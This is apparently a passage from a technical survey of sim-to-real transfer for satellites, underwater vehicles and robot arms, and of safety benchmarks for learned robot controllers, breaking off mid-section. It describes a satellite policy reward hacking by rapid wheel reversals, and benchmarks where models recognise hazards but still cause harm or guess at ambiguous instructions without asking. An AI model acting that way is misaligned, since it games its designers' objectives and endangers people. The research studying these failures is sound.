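Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the policy tolerates errors in them. The technique was first used on images. In a 2017 experiment described by He and Xu, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres without any training on real photographs. Other groups soon varied mass, friction and delay in the same way.

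The training of *AquaOrbit*, the underwater robot that circles a target, shows the steps:

1. The developers began with the best model they had, an open-source simulation of a common underwater robot called the BlueROV2.
2. They chose what to vary and by how much. They multiplied the drag by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and did the same with the added mass, meaning the water that a vehicle has to push along as it accelerates. They also moved the centre of buoyancy, delayed the camera's measurements by three to five frames, and hid the target at random.
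3. At the start of each practice run, the computer drew new values. With 4,096 simulated vehicles running at once, the policy controlled thousands of slightly different robots in its first minutes.
4. Training adjusted the weights to raise the average reward across all of them.
5. The developers froze the weights and ran the policy on the real robot without further training, which engineers call zero-shot transfer.

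If $\xi$ stands for the list of varied parameters and $p$ for the ranges they come from, the training maximizes

$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[ J(\pi, \xi) \right]$$

A model can perform well on average but very poorly under a few combinations of conditions. Some methods train on the worst cases instead, which He and Xu consider worthwhile when failure is expensive but wasteful otherwise.

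Before step 5, AquaOrbit's developers also tested the policy in a second simulator with a different physics engine, where it completed all 20 trials with a moving target. A policy that relied on a quirk of the original simulator would probably have failed there.

#### How much variation helps

Cai, Chang and Girdhar (2024), in *Learning to Swim*, measured the benefit of randomisation on a simulated 23-kilogram AUV. They trained one policy without randomisation, one with moderate variation in the vehicle's volume and centre of buoyancy, and one with ranges twice as wide. They then tested each policy on a simulated vehicle with 1.5 litres less volume and its centre of buoyancy moved 20 centimetres forward. The mean squared position error was 0.108 without randomisation, 0.081 with moderate ranges and 0.104 with wide ones, so doubling the ranges removed most of the improvement in position. Both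 the moderate and wide ranges roughly halved the orientation error.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a likely reason. A policy trained across very different dynamics may favour actions that are safe for all of them, and so behave too cautiously on any one machine. However, an ordinary test may not reveal this drawback. On the unchanged vehicle, the policy trained with the widest ranges performed slightly better than the other two.

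#### What randomisation leaves out

Domain randomisation covers only the parameters that somebody thought to vary. It also leaves the simulator's equations as they were, and as *World Models* (2026) notes, the structure of those equations may not match reality. Suppose a simulator works out the drag on an underwater vehicle separately for forward and sideways motion:

$$\begin{pmatrix} F_x \\ F_y \end{pmatrix} = -\begin{pmatrix} d_x & 0 \\ 0 & d_y \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} v_x \\ v_y \end{pmatrix}$$

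If somebody bolts a sensor housing to one side of the real vehicle, moving forward may also push it sideways. To represent that push, the matrix must have a nonzero number in its bottom-left corner. That entry is currently zero, and it stays zero whatever factors developers use to scale $d_x$ and $d_y$.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) states formally that, for walking robots, randomising the simulator's parameters can succeed only if some setting of those parameters could produce the difference between the real and simulated torques. Friction and slack inside real gears often cause differences that no setting can produce.

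He and Xu cite work from 2018 in which randomisation alone did not get a four-legged robot to walk. Its developers had to correct their model of the motors first, then randomise only what remained uncertain. Boats have given similar results. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) reports that, on a vessel that collects floating waste, a better model of the thrusters helped more than a better model of sensor noise. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026) describes a boat whose developers fitted the simulator to the hull's design and one set of real trajectories. The resulting policies held position and followed paths on a river without further training, though the paper warns that measured parameters do not guarantee better transfer.

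### LeLaR, a learned controller in orbit

Universities in Würzburg and Berlin developed InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. Its three reaction wheels turn it to face a chosen direction. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network in simulation to command the wheels, then tested it on the satellite.

#### Inputs, outputs and training

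The network takes in 39 numbers once a second. Eight describe the remaining turn, four for the present and four for a second earlier. The others cover the satellite's rotation, the speeds of the wheels, the Earth's magnetic field and the last command. Two successive states and the command between them are enough to estimate how strongly the satellite responds to a given torque. The network outputs three torques, one for each wheel. It is small enough to run in 38 milliseconds on the satellite's 40-megahertz processor.

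In training, the simulator varied the satellite's inertia, its resistance to being turned, by up to 15% on each axis. This range was generous because the team's final estimate differed from the design drawings by at most 2.5%. The team measured the sensor noise on a test model of the satellite in a vacuum chamber and increased it by 20% for training. They also varied the orbit and the error in cancelling the satellite's own magnetism, which pulls the satellite off target.

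The team trained the controller in two stages. The reward for the earlier version, the base-agent, increased as the satellite approached its target and fell if it rotated fast or moved away. After launch, the operators tightened the safety limits so that InnoCube's "safety cage", a separate monitor, would switch off the controller if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees a second about any axis. The base-agent had trained without this limit and might have exceeded it on a long turn. The team therefore produced the flight-agent by training the base-agent further, with a stronger penalty on rotation and an extra penalty above 10 degrees a second.

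They also added a penalty on jerky commands:

$$p_{\text{smooth}} = 50 \, \lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

where $a_t$ is the set of wheel commands at second $t$. Djebko and colleagues introduced it to prevent reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. A penalty on rotation still allows a policy to switch a wheel between full acceleration and full braking every second, because the satellite's average rotation can stay low while the wheel jerks back and forth. That may work in a simulator whose wheels respond promptly. A real wheel can respond late, so the reversals may arrive out of step and shake the satellite.

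The factor of 50 penalises this behaviour heavily. If commands run from −1 to 1, as the network's outputs do, reversing one wheel from full forward to full backward subtracts 200 points. A policy can gain at most 21 points in one second, when the satellite is motionless and exactly on target. A change of a tenth of full torque subtracts only half a point, so gentle corrections remain worthwhile.

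#### The manoeuvre of 30 October 2025

The base-agent made the first flight, on 30 October 2025, before the penalty on jerky commands existed. The satellite turned through about 149 degrees and settled within 1 degree of its target on all three axes after 114 seconds. The team counted the satellite as settled if it stayed within that limit for at least 15 seconds, and it stayed within 0.7 degrees for the remaining 276 seconds of the record.

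The operators had capped the wheels' acceleration at about a seventh of the maximum used in training, and their speed at less than a tenth. Training had not included these caps, but the policy still completed the turn. Feedback probably explains much of this. When a wheel delivers less torque than the policy commands, the error one second later is larger than it would have been with full torque, so the policy commands more. A conventional controller corrects itself in the same way.

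#### Repeated manoeuvres and the conventional controller

In December, the team tested the flight-agent and InnoCube's conventional controller on the same two programmes of turns.

| Programme | Flight-agent within 1° | Flight-agent's settling time | Conventional controller within 1° | Limit at which the conventional controller completed every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, the last six identical | 7 of 7 | 44 to 96 s | 3 of 7 | 1.8° |
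| Six different turns | 6 of 6 | 52 to 124 s | 2 of 6 | 2.0° |

These results are good, but they don't show that learned control is better than conventional control. The team had trained the flight-agent to reach a pointing accuracy of 1 degree, but nobody had tuned the conventional controller for that because the original mission needed only 17 degrees for one task and 90 degrees for another. Djebko and colleagues offer the figures as context, not as a direct comparison, and add that the conventional controller moved the satellite more smoothly.

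Most of the conventional controller's misses were in roll, the rotation about the satellite's long axis, and the published settings suggest a simple reason. For a roll error of 1 degree, the controller's formula gives a torque of about 7 millionths of a newton-metre. The simulation assumes that a wheel can deliver no less than 15 millionths, which the formula gives only when the error reaches about 2 degrees. The controller may therefore have stopped correcting at roughly the point where the satellite came to rest. Raising one number in the formula might have fixed much of the problem.

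The flight agent's settling times are more informative about the simulator. The simulation predicted that each of the six identical turns would take 36 to 38 seconds, but in orbit they took 44 to 96 seconds, with an average of 69. The final accuracy was about as good as in simulation, so measuring accuracy alone would reveal almost no performance gap. But every turn would have been too slow for a task that required the satellite to point at a ground station within 40 seconds.

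#### What the simulator missed

Much of the delay probably came from the wheels. After the operators switched them on, each wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond to commands, and the three often started at different times. The wheels also stuck at low speeds. During a turn on 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle.

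The speed readings were also unreliable. On 15 December, one wheel's reported speed jumped by about 185 revolutions a minute while the satellite's attitude did not change, so the jump must have been a measurement error. The simulator did not include the delays or the false readings.

One other departure from the plan fell within the training ranges. Only one of the two sets of electromagnets was available to cancel the satellite's magnetism, but the team had already trained the flight-agent with errors of up to 25% in that cancellation. Domain randomisation can explain how the agent handled this, but not how it handled the stuck wheels, because the team hadn't varied the wheels' response in training.

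#### What the gyroscope cannot show

InnoCube has no star tracker, a camera that determines a spacecraft's attitude (its orientation) from the stars. In these tests, the software set the starting attitude to a chosen value and then added up the rotation that the gyroscope measured. The controller used this running total to steer, and the team used it to judge the result.

A constant error in the gyroscope would therefore go unnoticed. An error of 0.02 degrees a second is about the typical size assumed in training for one axis before any correction for temperature. It would cause the satellite to drift 2 degrees away from its target in 100 seconds while the telemetry showed an error of zero. The team had corrected the gyroscope's known error after launch, so the remaining error is probably smaller, but only an independent sensor could confirm that.

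The test shows that the policy can bring the satellite to rest at the attitude its own sensor reports as correct, but not where the satellite was actually pointing. Each experiment lasted at most 15 minutes, which is too short to cover the build-up of wheel speed over hours that the team plans to study next. No wheel failed permanently, so the flights did not test that case either.

The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) went further, stating that the team had shown AI "can be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions". When it was published on 11 November, the only evidence was the first manoeuvre and a few follow-up tests. The test was also unusually low-risk, because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. A failed turn would be more dangerous for a probe that must keep its antenna pointed at Earth.

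#### A free-flying robot on the space station

Researchers could observe the result better in a second test in orbit, but the task was narrower. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. The researchers did not know whether Astrobee would carry a payload during the test, so they varied the robot's mass in training.

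In simulation, the policy reached its goal in 92% of runs at normal mass and in 89% when the mass varied by up to 100%. On the station, Astrobee undocked and stopped slightly short of its half-metre target, within the 10-centimetre tolerance. In a simulator, Astrobee's conventional controller tolerated changes in mass about as well as the policy did. The only hardware test with a payload, a robotic arm, took place on Earth, where Astrobee floated on air over a granite table and could move in just one plane. The policy therefore worked in weightlessness, but the evidence that it can handle a payload there still comes from simulation.

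### Underwater vehicles

A satellite in orbit meets very little resistance, and its inertia stays nearly constant. An underwater vehicle moves through water, which is about 800 times as dense as air. Its drag depends on its shape, speed and direction of motion, so a new sensor housing changes the drag. Currents are even harder to account for, because the vehicle usually has no measurement of the current it is about to enter.

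#### Learning drag from fluid simulation

CORL-AUV, whose policy sends commands directly to six thrusters, came out of an attempt to improve the drag model itself. Roche and colleagues trained policies with three versions of the model. One treats the vehicle as a box and calculates drag from its dimensions. Another uses coefficients that the team fitted to 89 trials in which the real vehicle coasted to a stop. These two versions calculate drag separately for each direction of motion and ignore any effect of one direction on another.

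The remaining version starts from computational fluid dynamics, which solves the equations for water flowing around a digital model of the hull. This captures sideways pushes and twists, but each case takes about 100 seconds to compute, far too slow for training. The team computed about 183,000 cases of straight motion and 90,000 of rotation, then trained two small neural networks to reproduce the forces, which they do about 700,000 times faster.

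Even this model is incomplete, because simulating every combination of straight motion and rotation would have taken decades of computing. The team instead treated the two separately and added the results. On a smaller set of combined cases, the typical force error was 15 newtons for the networks, 29 for the box and 41 for the fitted coefficients. The coasting trials were mostly slow, which put the fitted coefficients at a disadvantage at higher speeds. These errors are relative to another simulation, so they do not show how closely any of the models matches the forces in real water.

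In the most revealing experiment, the team bolted 0.907 kilograms to the stern of the 26-kilogram vehicle and had it trace three sides of a square in a tank, five times for each policy. They had calculated how far the weight would shift the vehicle's balance and had widened the training ranges to cover it. In simulation, the box policy lost nearly half its reward, but the policies trained with the networks and with the fitted coefficients still scored well, so a developer relying on the simulator would have expected those two to work.

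| Drag model in training | Simulated reward with wider ranges | Waypoints reached with the extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on fluid simulation | About the same | 15 of 15 |
| Coefficients fitted to coasting trials | About the same | 0 of 15 |
| Box | Nearly halved | 0 of 15 |

Two policies failed completely even though the extra weight was within the range the training was meant to cover, so randomisation had not made up for a poor drag model. In tank tests without the weight, policies trained with the networks had also performed most consistently across three versions of the reward. Roche and colleagues suspect this was largely because the networks include effects of one direction of motion on another. The same effects may explain the failures with the weight on, but the team tested only one policy per drag model in that experiment, and training runs that differ only in their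 random numbers can produce policies of different quality. Testing several policies per model would provide much stronger evidence.

In the sea trial, the vehicle ran without the extra weight in a relatively calm part of Lameshur Bay. Each policy covered 15 stretches of four metres. Compared with the box model, the networks reduced the median distance from the path by 19% and the thruster effort by 31%. The team noticed a small current running almost parallel to two sides of the course. A sheltered bay is a harder test than a tank, but a much easier one than the open ocean. The project's page, Roche's *CORAL-AUV*, has a video from May 2026 of the vehicle exploring a coral reef under learned control.

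#### Docking in a test tank

Docking adds contact between the vehicle and the station, which simulators also model poorly. Chaarani, Palomeras and Ridao (2026), in *Sim-to-reality adaptation for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to an underwater docking application*, trained a policy to lower the Girona AUV into a docking station from above. Funnels on the station guide the vehicle in and leave 25 centimetres of clearance each way.

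The team put much of their effort into sensor error. They added random noise to the station's position in proportion to its distance, and added more whenever the station was out of the camera's view. Without this extra noise, the standard deviation was 25 centimetres at three metres and about 4 centimetres at half a metre. The simulator included collisions, and the reward penalized hard ones.

The policy docked in over 90% of simulated attempts. In a tank measuring 19 by 9 metres and 5 metres deep, it succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are far too few to tell whether the real rate is lower than the simulated one. The team does not explain the two failures. An explanation would be more useful than the percentage, because a missed camera detection and a bad push from the thrusters need different repairs.

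The team limited the forces in the tank to 25% or 50% of the vehicle's maximum for safety, and the policy coped with these limits, as LeLaR's did with its own. It had learned to pitch the vehicle to brake, and to swing it slightly from side to side as it entered the funnels. The swinging appeared both in simulation and in the tank, and Chaarani and colleagues conclude that it helps the vehicle slide in. But this tactic depends on how the vehicle touches the station, and the simulated station had only the funnels, without the metal frame around them. The team has left changing currents and a moving station to future work, and a real dock in a harbour or on the seabed might well have both.

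### Does a successful transfer show that a policy is robust?

Developers often present a zero-shot transfer as proof of robustness. The policy trained only in simulation, the real machine differed from the simulator, and the policy worked anyway, so it must be able to handle differences. The trouble lies in the last step, because robustness only has a meaning relative to a stated set of differences. If $D$ is that set, a policy is robust over $D$ when

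$$J(\pi, \delta) \geq J_{\min} \quad \text{for every } \delta \in D$$

where $J_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable performance. A successful trial shows that this holds for the particular $\delta$ of that machine on that day.

| Trial | Setting | Unmodelled or new conditions that the policy handled | Conditions still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, Djebko and colleagues | Low Earth orbit | Late wheels, false speed readings, lower torque | Permanent wheel failure, hours of operation |
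| Free-flying robot, Stewart and colleagues | Inside the space station | Real fans in weightlessness | A payload in orbit |
| Survey AUV, Roche and colleagues | Tank and calm bay | A small current | Strong currents, deep water |
| Docking AUV, Chaarani and colleagues | Tank | Capped forces, real contact | Changing currents, a moving station |
| Orbiting robot, *AquaOrbit* | Indoor pond | Two types of path absent from training | Open water |

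The satellite's policy coped with stuck wheels that nobody had planned, and a policy that copes with one surprise seems more likely to cope with another. But the wheels started again after a few seconds, and the false readings also passed. Feedback is good at correcting temporary errors, but lasting differences can be harder to correct. When Cai and colleagues dragged their AUV aside with a stick in a tank, the policy brought it back every time, but the vehicle settled at a slight tilt and a little to one side of its target. They thought this happened because the policy had learned what works on average and could not adjust to the vehicle it was controlling.

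Some newer policies adjust to changed conditions. He and Xu describe rapid motor adaptation, in which a second network estimates the current conditions from the robot's recent motion and passes the estimate to the policy. A walking robot using this method adapted within a fraction of a second. But the second network also learned in simulation, so its estimates may be wrong for conditions the simulator could not produce.

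CORL-AUV shows this risk most clearly. Policies trained with the two simpler drag models worked well enough in the bay for the team to measure them over 15 stretches each. With 3.5% more weight, newly trained policies using the same two models did not reach a single waypoint. If the team had stopped after the bay tests, it would have seen a successful transfer at sea and no sign of this problem.

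Published studies rarely show more than a single successful transfer. He and Xu surveyed 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, including transfer from simulation, and graded the main claim in each. Only 15 of the papers both isolated the effect of what they transferred and reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication.

Ordinary changes in the sea can be as large as the one that made those policies fail. The CORL-AUV vehicle displaces about 26 litres. Seawater is nearly 3% denser than fresh water, so moving from a freshwater tank to the sea adds about 0.7 kilograms of lift. Operators normally correct for this by adding weights before a dive. Several kilometres down, colder, denser water and the compression of the hull change the vehicle's buoyancy again, and operators can't adjust the weights by hand.

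Developers can learn more by changing the machine on purpose, as Roche and colleagues did. Spacecraft offer few chances for that, but Aljalbout and colleagues describe a cheaper check. Engineers take the commands from a real run, feed them into the simulator, and measure how far the simulated states $s_t^{\text{sim}}$ depart from the recorded ones over $T$ steps:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\rVert^2$$

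On InnoCube, the wheels' dead time would be obvious because the simulated satellite would begin to turn up to 20 seconds before the real one. Djebko and colleagues chose not to correct their simulator after launch because they wanted to test whether the policy would work without the correction. That made sense for an experiment on a satellite that could safely tumble. A team whose spacecraft depended on the controller would do better to correct the simulator and retrain the policy.

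## Dangerous actions when nothing seems broken

Correcting a simulator and retraining can make a policy more accurate, but a robot can also do harm by accurately carrying out the wrong action. After an accident, engineers usually look for a broken part first, although there may not be one if a learned model chose the action.

### Three ways to spill boiling water

A robot arm pouring boiling water from a kettle into a mug could do harm through a fault, meaning that a component stops working as designed. For example, if a gripper motor loses power, the fingers may open and drop the kettle. Engineers have long experience with faults and guard against them with self-tests, spare parts and better components.

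The arm could also do harm through a functional insufficiency, where every component works as designed but the design isn't good enough for its setting. Depth cameras often measure straight through glass, so the model may estimate that a transparent mug is three centimetres farther back than it is, and the arm may pour onto the worktop. A self-test would find no fault, because any camera of that type returns the same reading for glass. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of hazard, such as a car's emergency braking failing to respond to a lorry lying on its side even though the radar and cameras are working properly. Distribution shift is a common cause of these hazards in learned models.

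A semantic hazard is a danger that comes from what an action means in its setting, not from the movement itself. Suppose a robot arm pours water from a kettle into a mug, and then somebody moves the mug and rests a hand in its place. The next time, the arm goes to the same point, tilts the kettle at the same speed and pours the same amount of water onto the hand.

Nobody could tell these two pours apart from the arm's movement. Let $\tau$ be the trajectory, meaning the full record of the arm's positions, speeds and forces, and let $h$ be 1 if the action does harm and 0 if it doesn't:

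$$h(\tau, \text{mug}) = 0, \qquad h(\tau, \text{hand}) = 1$$

A check that uses only $\tau$ gives the same result in both cases, so it either allows the scald or blocks every pour. Limits on the arm's speed, force and tilt have the same weakness. A force sensor in the wrist doesn't help either, because the kettle gets lighter at the same rate in both cases. A useful check must determine what is under the spout and whether the water is hot, and a camera may not show the temperature.

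One could also call the scald a functional insufficiency, since a better robot would have detected the hand, but the two problems need different repairs. More accurate pouring would fix the glass mug problem but make the robot more likely to hit the hand.

The same distinction applies to spacecraft and underwater vehicles. InnoCube's turn of 149 degrees endangered nothing, but the same turn could ruin a space telescope's detector if it swept the open telescope across the Sun. An AUV does little damage when it settles on sand, but it may break a cold-water coral that took centuries to grow if it settles there instead.

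### Silent failure

In a silent failure, a model acts on wrong information about the world, and neither its output nor the machine's diagnostics show a problem. A policy produces an action for any input, and it can't flag input that makes no sense unless its developers add a way to do so. Some policies assign probabilities to their actions, but a high probability means only that the action resembles what demonstrators did in similar-looking situations. The image the policy is acting on could still be wrong or out of date.

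Suppose an AUV is six metres above the seabed and has to descend to five. If its sonar stops sending readings, the software can easily detect the gap. But if the sonar keeps repeating "six metres", the controller holds the nose down because the one-metre error never shrinks. Descending at 20 centimetres a second, the vehicle hits the bottom after 30 seconds. Until then, the controller appears from its log to be responding correctly to a small error.

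Models that interpret instructions can also fail without any visible sign. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) examines cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed to hold back when it should have. In the largest group, 964 cases, the instruction was ambiguous and the model picked one plausible target instead of outputting a clarifying question. In another 110, it treated a matter of taste, such as which object is the "ugliest", as if it were visible in the image. Anyone watching would see the robot go straight to an object, with no sign that the choice was arbitrary.

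### Blackout and frozen images

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested what vision-language-action models do when a camera fails. The models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T, controlled a robot arm using two cameras, one overlooking the scene and one on the wrist. In a blackout, the model received a black image. In a freeze, it kept receiving the image captured when the fault began. The researchers trained each model with and without proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own position and grip.

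Most published tests report only whether the robot finished its task. Suh and colleagues also recorded physical events in simulation, including:

- contact with anything other than the target object
- moving another object by more than two centimetres
- a contact force above 100 newtons, about the weight of ten kilograms, for at least a quarter of a second
- a joint exceeding its speed limit
- dropping the target object.

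The table shows the percentage of 150 simulated attempts that had each outcome, for models with proprioception and a fault present from the start. With both cameras working, π0.5 completed 95.3% of attempts and GR00T 99.3%, with no high forces or excessive joint speeds.

| Model and faulty camera | Fault | Task completed | Sustained high force | Joint over its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, wrist | Blackout | 21.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
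| π0.5, wrist | Frozen | 0.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| π0.5, scene | Blackout | 23.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, scene | Frozen | 2.7% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| GR00T, wrist | Blackout | 8.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| GR00T, wrist | Frozen | 0.0% | 28.0% | 82.0% |
| GR00T, scene | Blackout | 44.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GR00T, scene | Frozen | 7.3% | 16.0% | 60.0% |

Freezing the image was clearly worse, but task success rates alone would not show how much worse. With a faulty wrist camera, GR00T nearly always failed the task whether or not the image was frozen, but a joint exceeded its speed limit about 25 times as often when it was.

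The likely reason is the same as for the AUV's stuck sonar. A frozen image looks normal, and for the first second the model's commands point in almost the same direction as with a working camera. But the image never shows the arm arriving, so the model keeps sending commands suited to an arm that has barely moved. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after a wrist image froze, the commands typically pointed at about a right angle to the correct ones.

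A black image changes the commands immediately. Suh and colleagues suggest that it also makes the arm move less, which would limit the damage. This explanation fits the results for the scene camera, where a blackout cut the average size of π0.5's movement commands from 0.76 to 0.58 and a freeze cut it only to 0.71. But with the wrist camera, the average was 0.67 for a blackout and 0.65 for a freeze, so the direction of movement probably mattered more than the amount.

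Dropped objects are a partial exception. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, blackout caused more drops than freezing, at 4.0% against 2.0% for π0.5 and 6.7% against 4.0% for GR00T. The differences are only three or four attempts in 150, so they could easily be chance. Removing proprioception had a much larger effect, raising drops under wrist blackout to 28.7% for π0.5 and 42.7% for GR00T, probably because the model then had neither an image of the object in the gripper nor a measurement of how far the fingers had closed.

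The team repeated part of the test on a real arm that put a block in a bowl, with ten attempts per condition. With proprioception, π0.5 succeeded ten times with working cameras, nine times with the scene camera blacked out, five times with it frozen, and never with the wrist camera blacked out or frozen. In two of the nine successes, the arm also touched something other than the block. Freezing had brought the simulated arm closer to its joint limits, but it did not consistently do so on the real arm, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other robots.

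Training on blacked-out images helped even when the camera froze, raising π0.5's success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7% to 53.0%. But some repairs introduced new risks. Replacing the black image's internal representation with an average of normal ones raised success under scene blackout from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of attempts that disturbed other objects from 6.7% to 13.3%. The model may have treated the average as a real view and moved the robot less cautiously.

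Replacing a bad image also requires detecting that it is bad. Ordinary code can detect a complete freeze, because sensor noise means that two successive images from a working camera almost never match in every pixel. A timestamp can also reveal an old image. The more dangerous of the two faults is therefore easy to detect, as long as the developers include the check.

### Recognizing danger in a question

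Detecting a semantic hazard is harder than detecting a frozen image, because the image is correct and the danger is in what it shows. To handle the hazard, a model has to recognize the danger and act differently as a result. Many tests ask the model a question, which measures only whether it recognizes the danger.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. The first contains 319 written scenarios based on injury reports from US hospitals, such as a three-year-old with a pill from a grandmother's pill case. Models answer multiple-choice questions about the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action. The second part has 287 generated videos, 94 of which show a realistic injury. The third has 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's own body, such as a weight limit. The model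 must point to objects the robot may handle, and it breaks the rule if it points to a forbidden one.

Jindal and colleagues tested the leading models of September 2025. On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best models scored only 74% when judging how an action would change the risk. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate at recognizing risks in videos than in text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate. On the images, even the best model broke the rule 38.6% of the time, and the worst broke it 75% of the time. The top models' errors most often involved the shape and type of the gripper, which suggests that models learn more from their training data about injuries to people than about the limits of a particular robot.

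These models are now more than a year old. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 1,632 tasks with a wider choice of answers. A model could proceed, refuse, ask for clarification or continue with precautions. In tasks that showed a sequence of images, it could also recover from a failure or hand over to a person. An answer scored only if it made the right choice, explained the risk and proposed a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. Many answers failed because the proposed next step was inadequate. When GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and identified the risk in sequences that called for precautions, its proposed handling was still inadequate 27.1% of the time. For example, a model might identify a hot pan as dangerous but propose a way of carrying it that would still burn someone.

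### Avoiding danger in motion

A text answer can't show whether a robot would avoid the hazard when acting. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test close to the kettle example. It pairs a safe task with an unsafe "twin" that needs the same movement in the same scene but has a different object or target. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on either a tray or a cooktop. Other pairs involve pouring, or pushing an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket.

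HazardArena has 51 tasks in seven categories of hazard, and its main experiment used ten pairs, each with a safe task and an unsafe one. Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only, then gave them both safe and unsafe instructions. As training made the models better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. By the end of training, π0, one of the four models, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones.

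Even the 33% understates the danger, because a robot may fail to complete a harmful task only because it is clumsy. The test therefore also records when a robot "commits", or reaches a position just before the harm becomes irreversible. π0 committed in 61% of unsafe attempts. On the socket task, a model called NORA committed in 62% of unsafe attempts, against 46% for another model, VLA-Adapter, even though NORA looks slightly safer by completed attempts alone (34% against 36%).

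Chen and colleagues repeated five pairs of safe and unsafe tasks on a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. It handed over a harmless object in 89% of trials and a dangerous one in 82%. After further training that included examples of approaching the object and then withdrawing, it completed the unsafe task in only two of 500 trials (0.4%) and did the safe tasks as well as before.

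That is a large improvement, but the examples of withdrawing had the same scenario structure as the tests. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions looked alike. The model may have learned which instructions to decline in these scenes without learning to judge danger in new ones.

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested recognition and motion separately, using 75 simulated tasks. Sixty of these test movement, such as picking up an object without hitting clutter or a person's hand. The team trained eight vision-language-action models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, and π0.5 did best overall. Depending on the difficulty, it succeeded in 83% to 89% of attempts at handling objects around people, but only 51% to 59% when it had to move around a hand holding something. In the hardest version of the hand task, with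 unfamiliar objects and hand positions, it collided in 10% of attempts, while a conventional planner given the exact positions of all the obstacles succeeded in 87% and never collided. Most of π0.5's failures on the hand task were not collisions. Across the benchmark, arms often stopped too early, wavered or ran out of time.

In the other 15 tasks, the model judges whether an instruction is safe, and the arm does not move. Two other models were tested on these. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those that were dangerous for physical reasons and 20% of the subtlest ones. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. Each score comes from only five tasks. No model took both parts, so the results can't show whether a model that recognizes a hazard would also avoid it.

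#### The same model, asked and acting

LBJ-Bench, from *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to answering that question. It has 91 simulated household scenes in which following the instruction would cause harm, such as "close the microwave" while a cat is in the way of the door, and 12 safe scenes for comparison. The team first showed twelve general-purpose models the scene and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. They then let each model control the robot through simple commands, such as picking up, placing and moving, or refuse.

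| Model | Judged the instruction risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

GPT-6 Luna had one of the best scores for recognizing hazards when asked about them, yet its safety record when carrying out tasks was one of the worst. Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm, but only because it failed at nearly everything it tried. The recognition scores cover only hazardous instructions, so a model that called every task risky would score 100%. They may therefore overstate how well the models distinguish dangerous tasks from safe ones.

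Chang and colleagues classified the harmful attempts using the short comments the models wrote after each set of actions. In 48.7% of the attempts, the comments neither mentioned the person, animal or object at risk nor identified the source of the danger as a hazard. In another 26.2%, the model mentioned them correctly but did not connect them with any danger, as when it planned to set something down "just left of the baby". In 16.3%, the model recognized a danger and went ahead anyway. Most of Claude Fable 5.2's failures were of this kind. For example, it carefully kept the arm away from a baby but placed medicine within the baby's reach. The remaining 8.7% came from misreading the scene.

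The eight vision-language-action models in the same test almost never stayed still when an instruction was dangerous. Further training on harmless tasks raised π0.5's harm rate from 19.0% to 34.6%, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' result on different tasks. LBJ-Bench has no real heat, poison or breakage, so "harm" means that the objects reached a dangerous arrangement.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini Robotics 2

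Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, divides the work between a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and a vision-language-action model that moves the robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can give the reasoning model access to the action model as a tool, so each movement begins with a request that the reasoning model can withhold.

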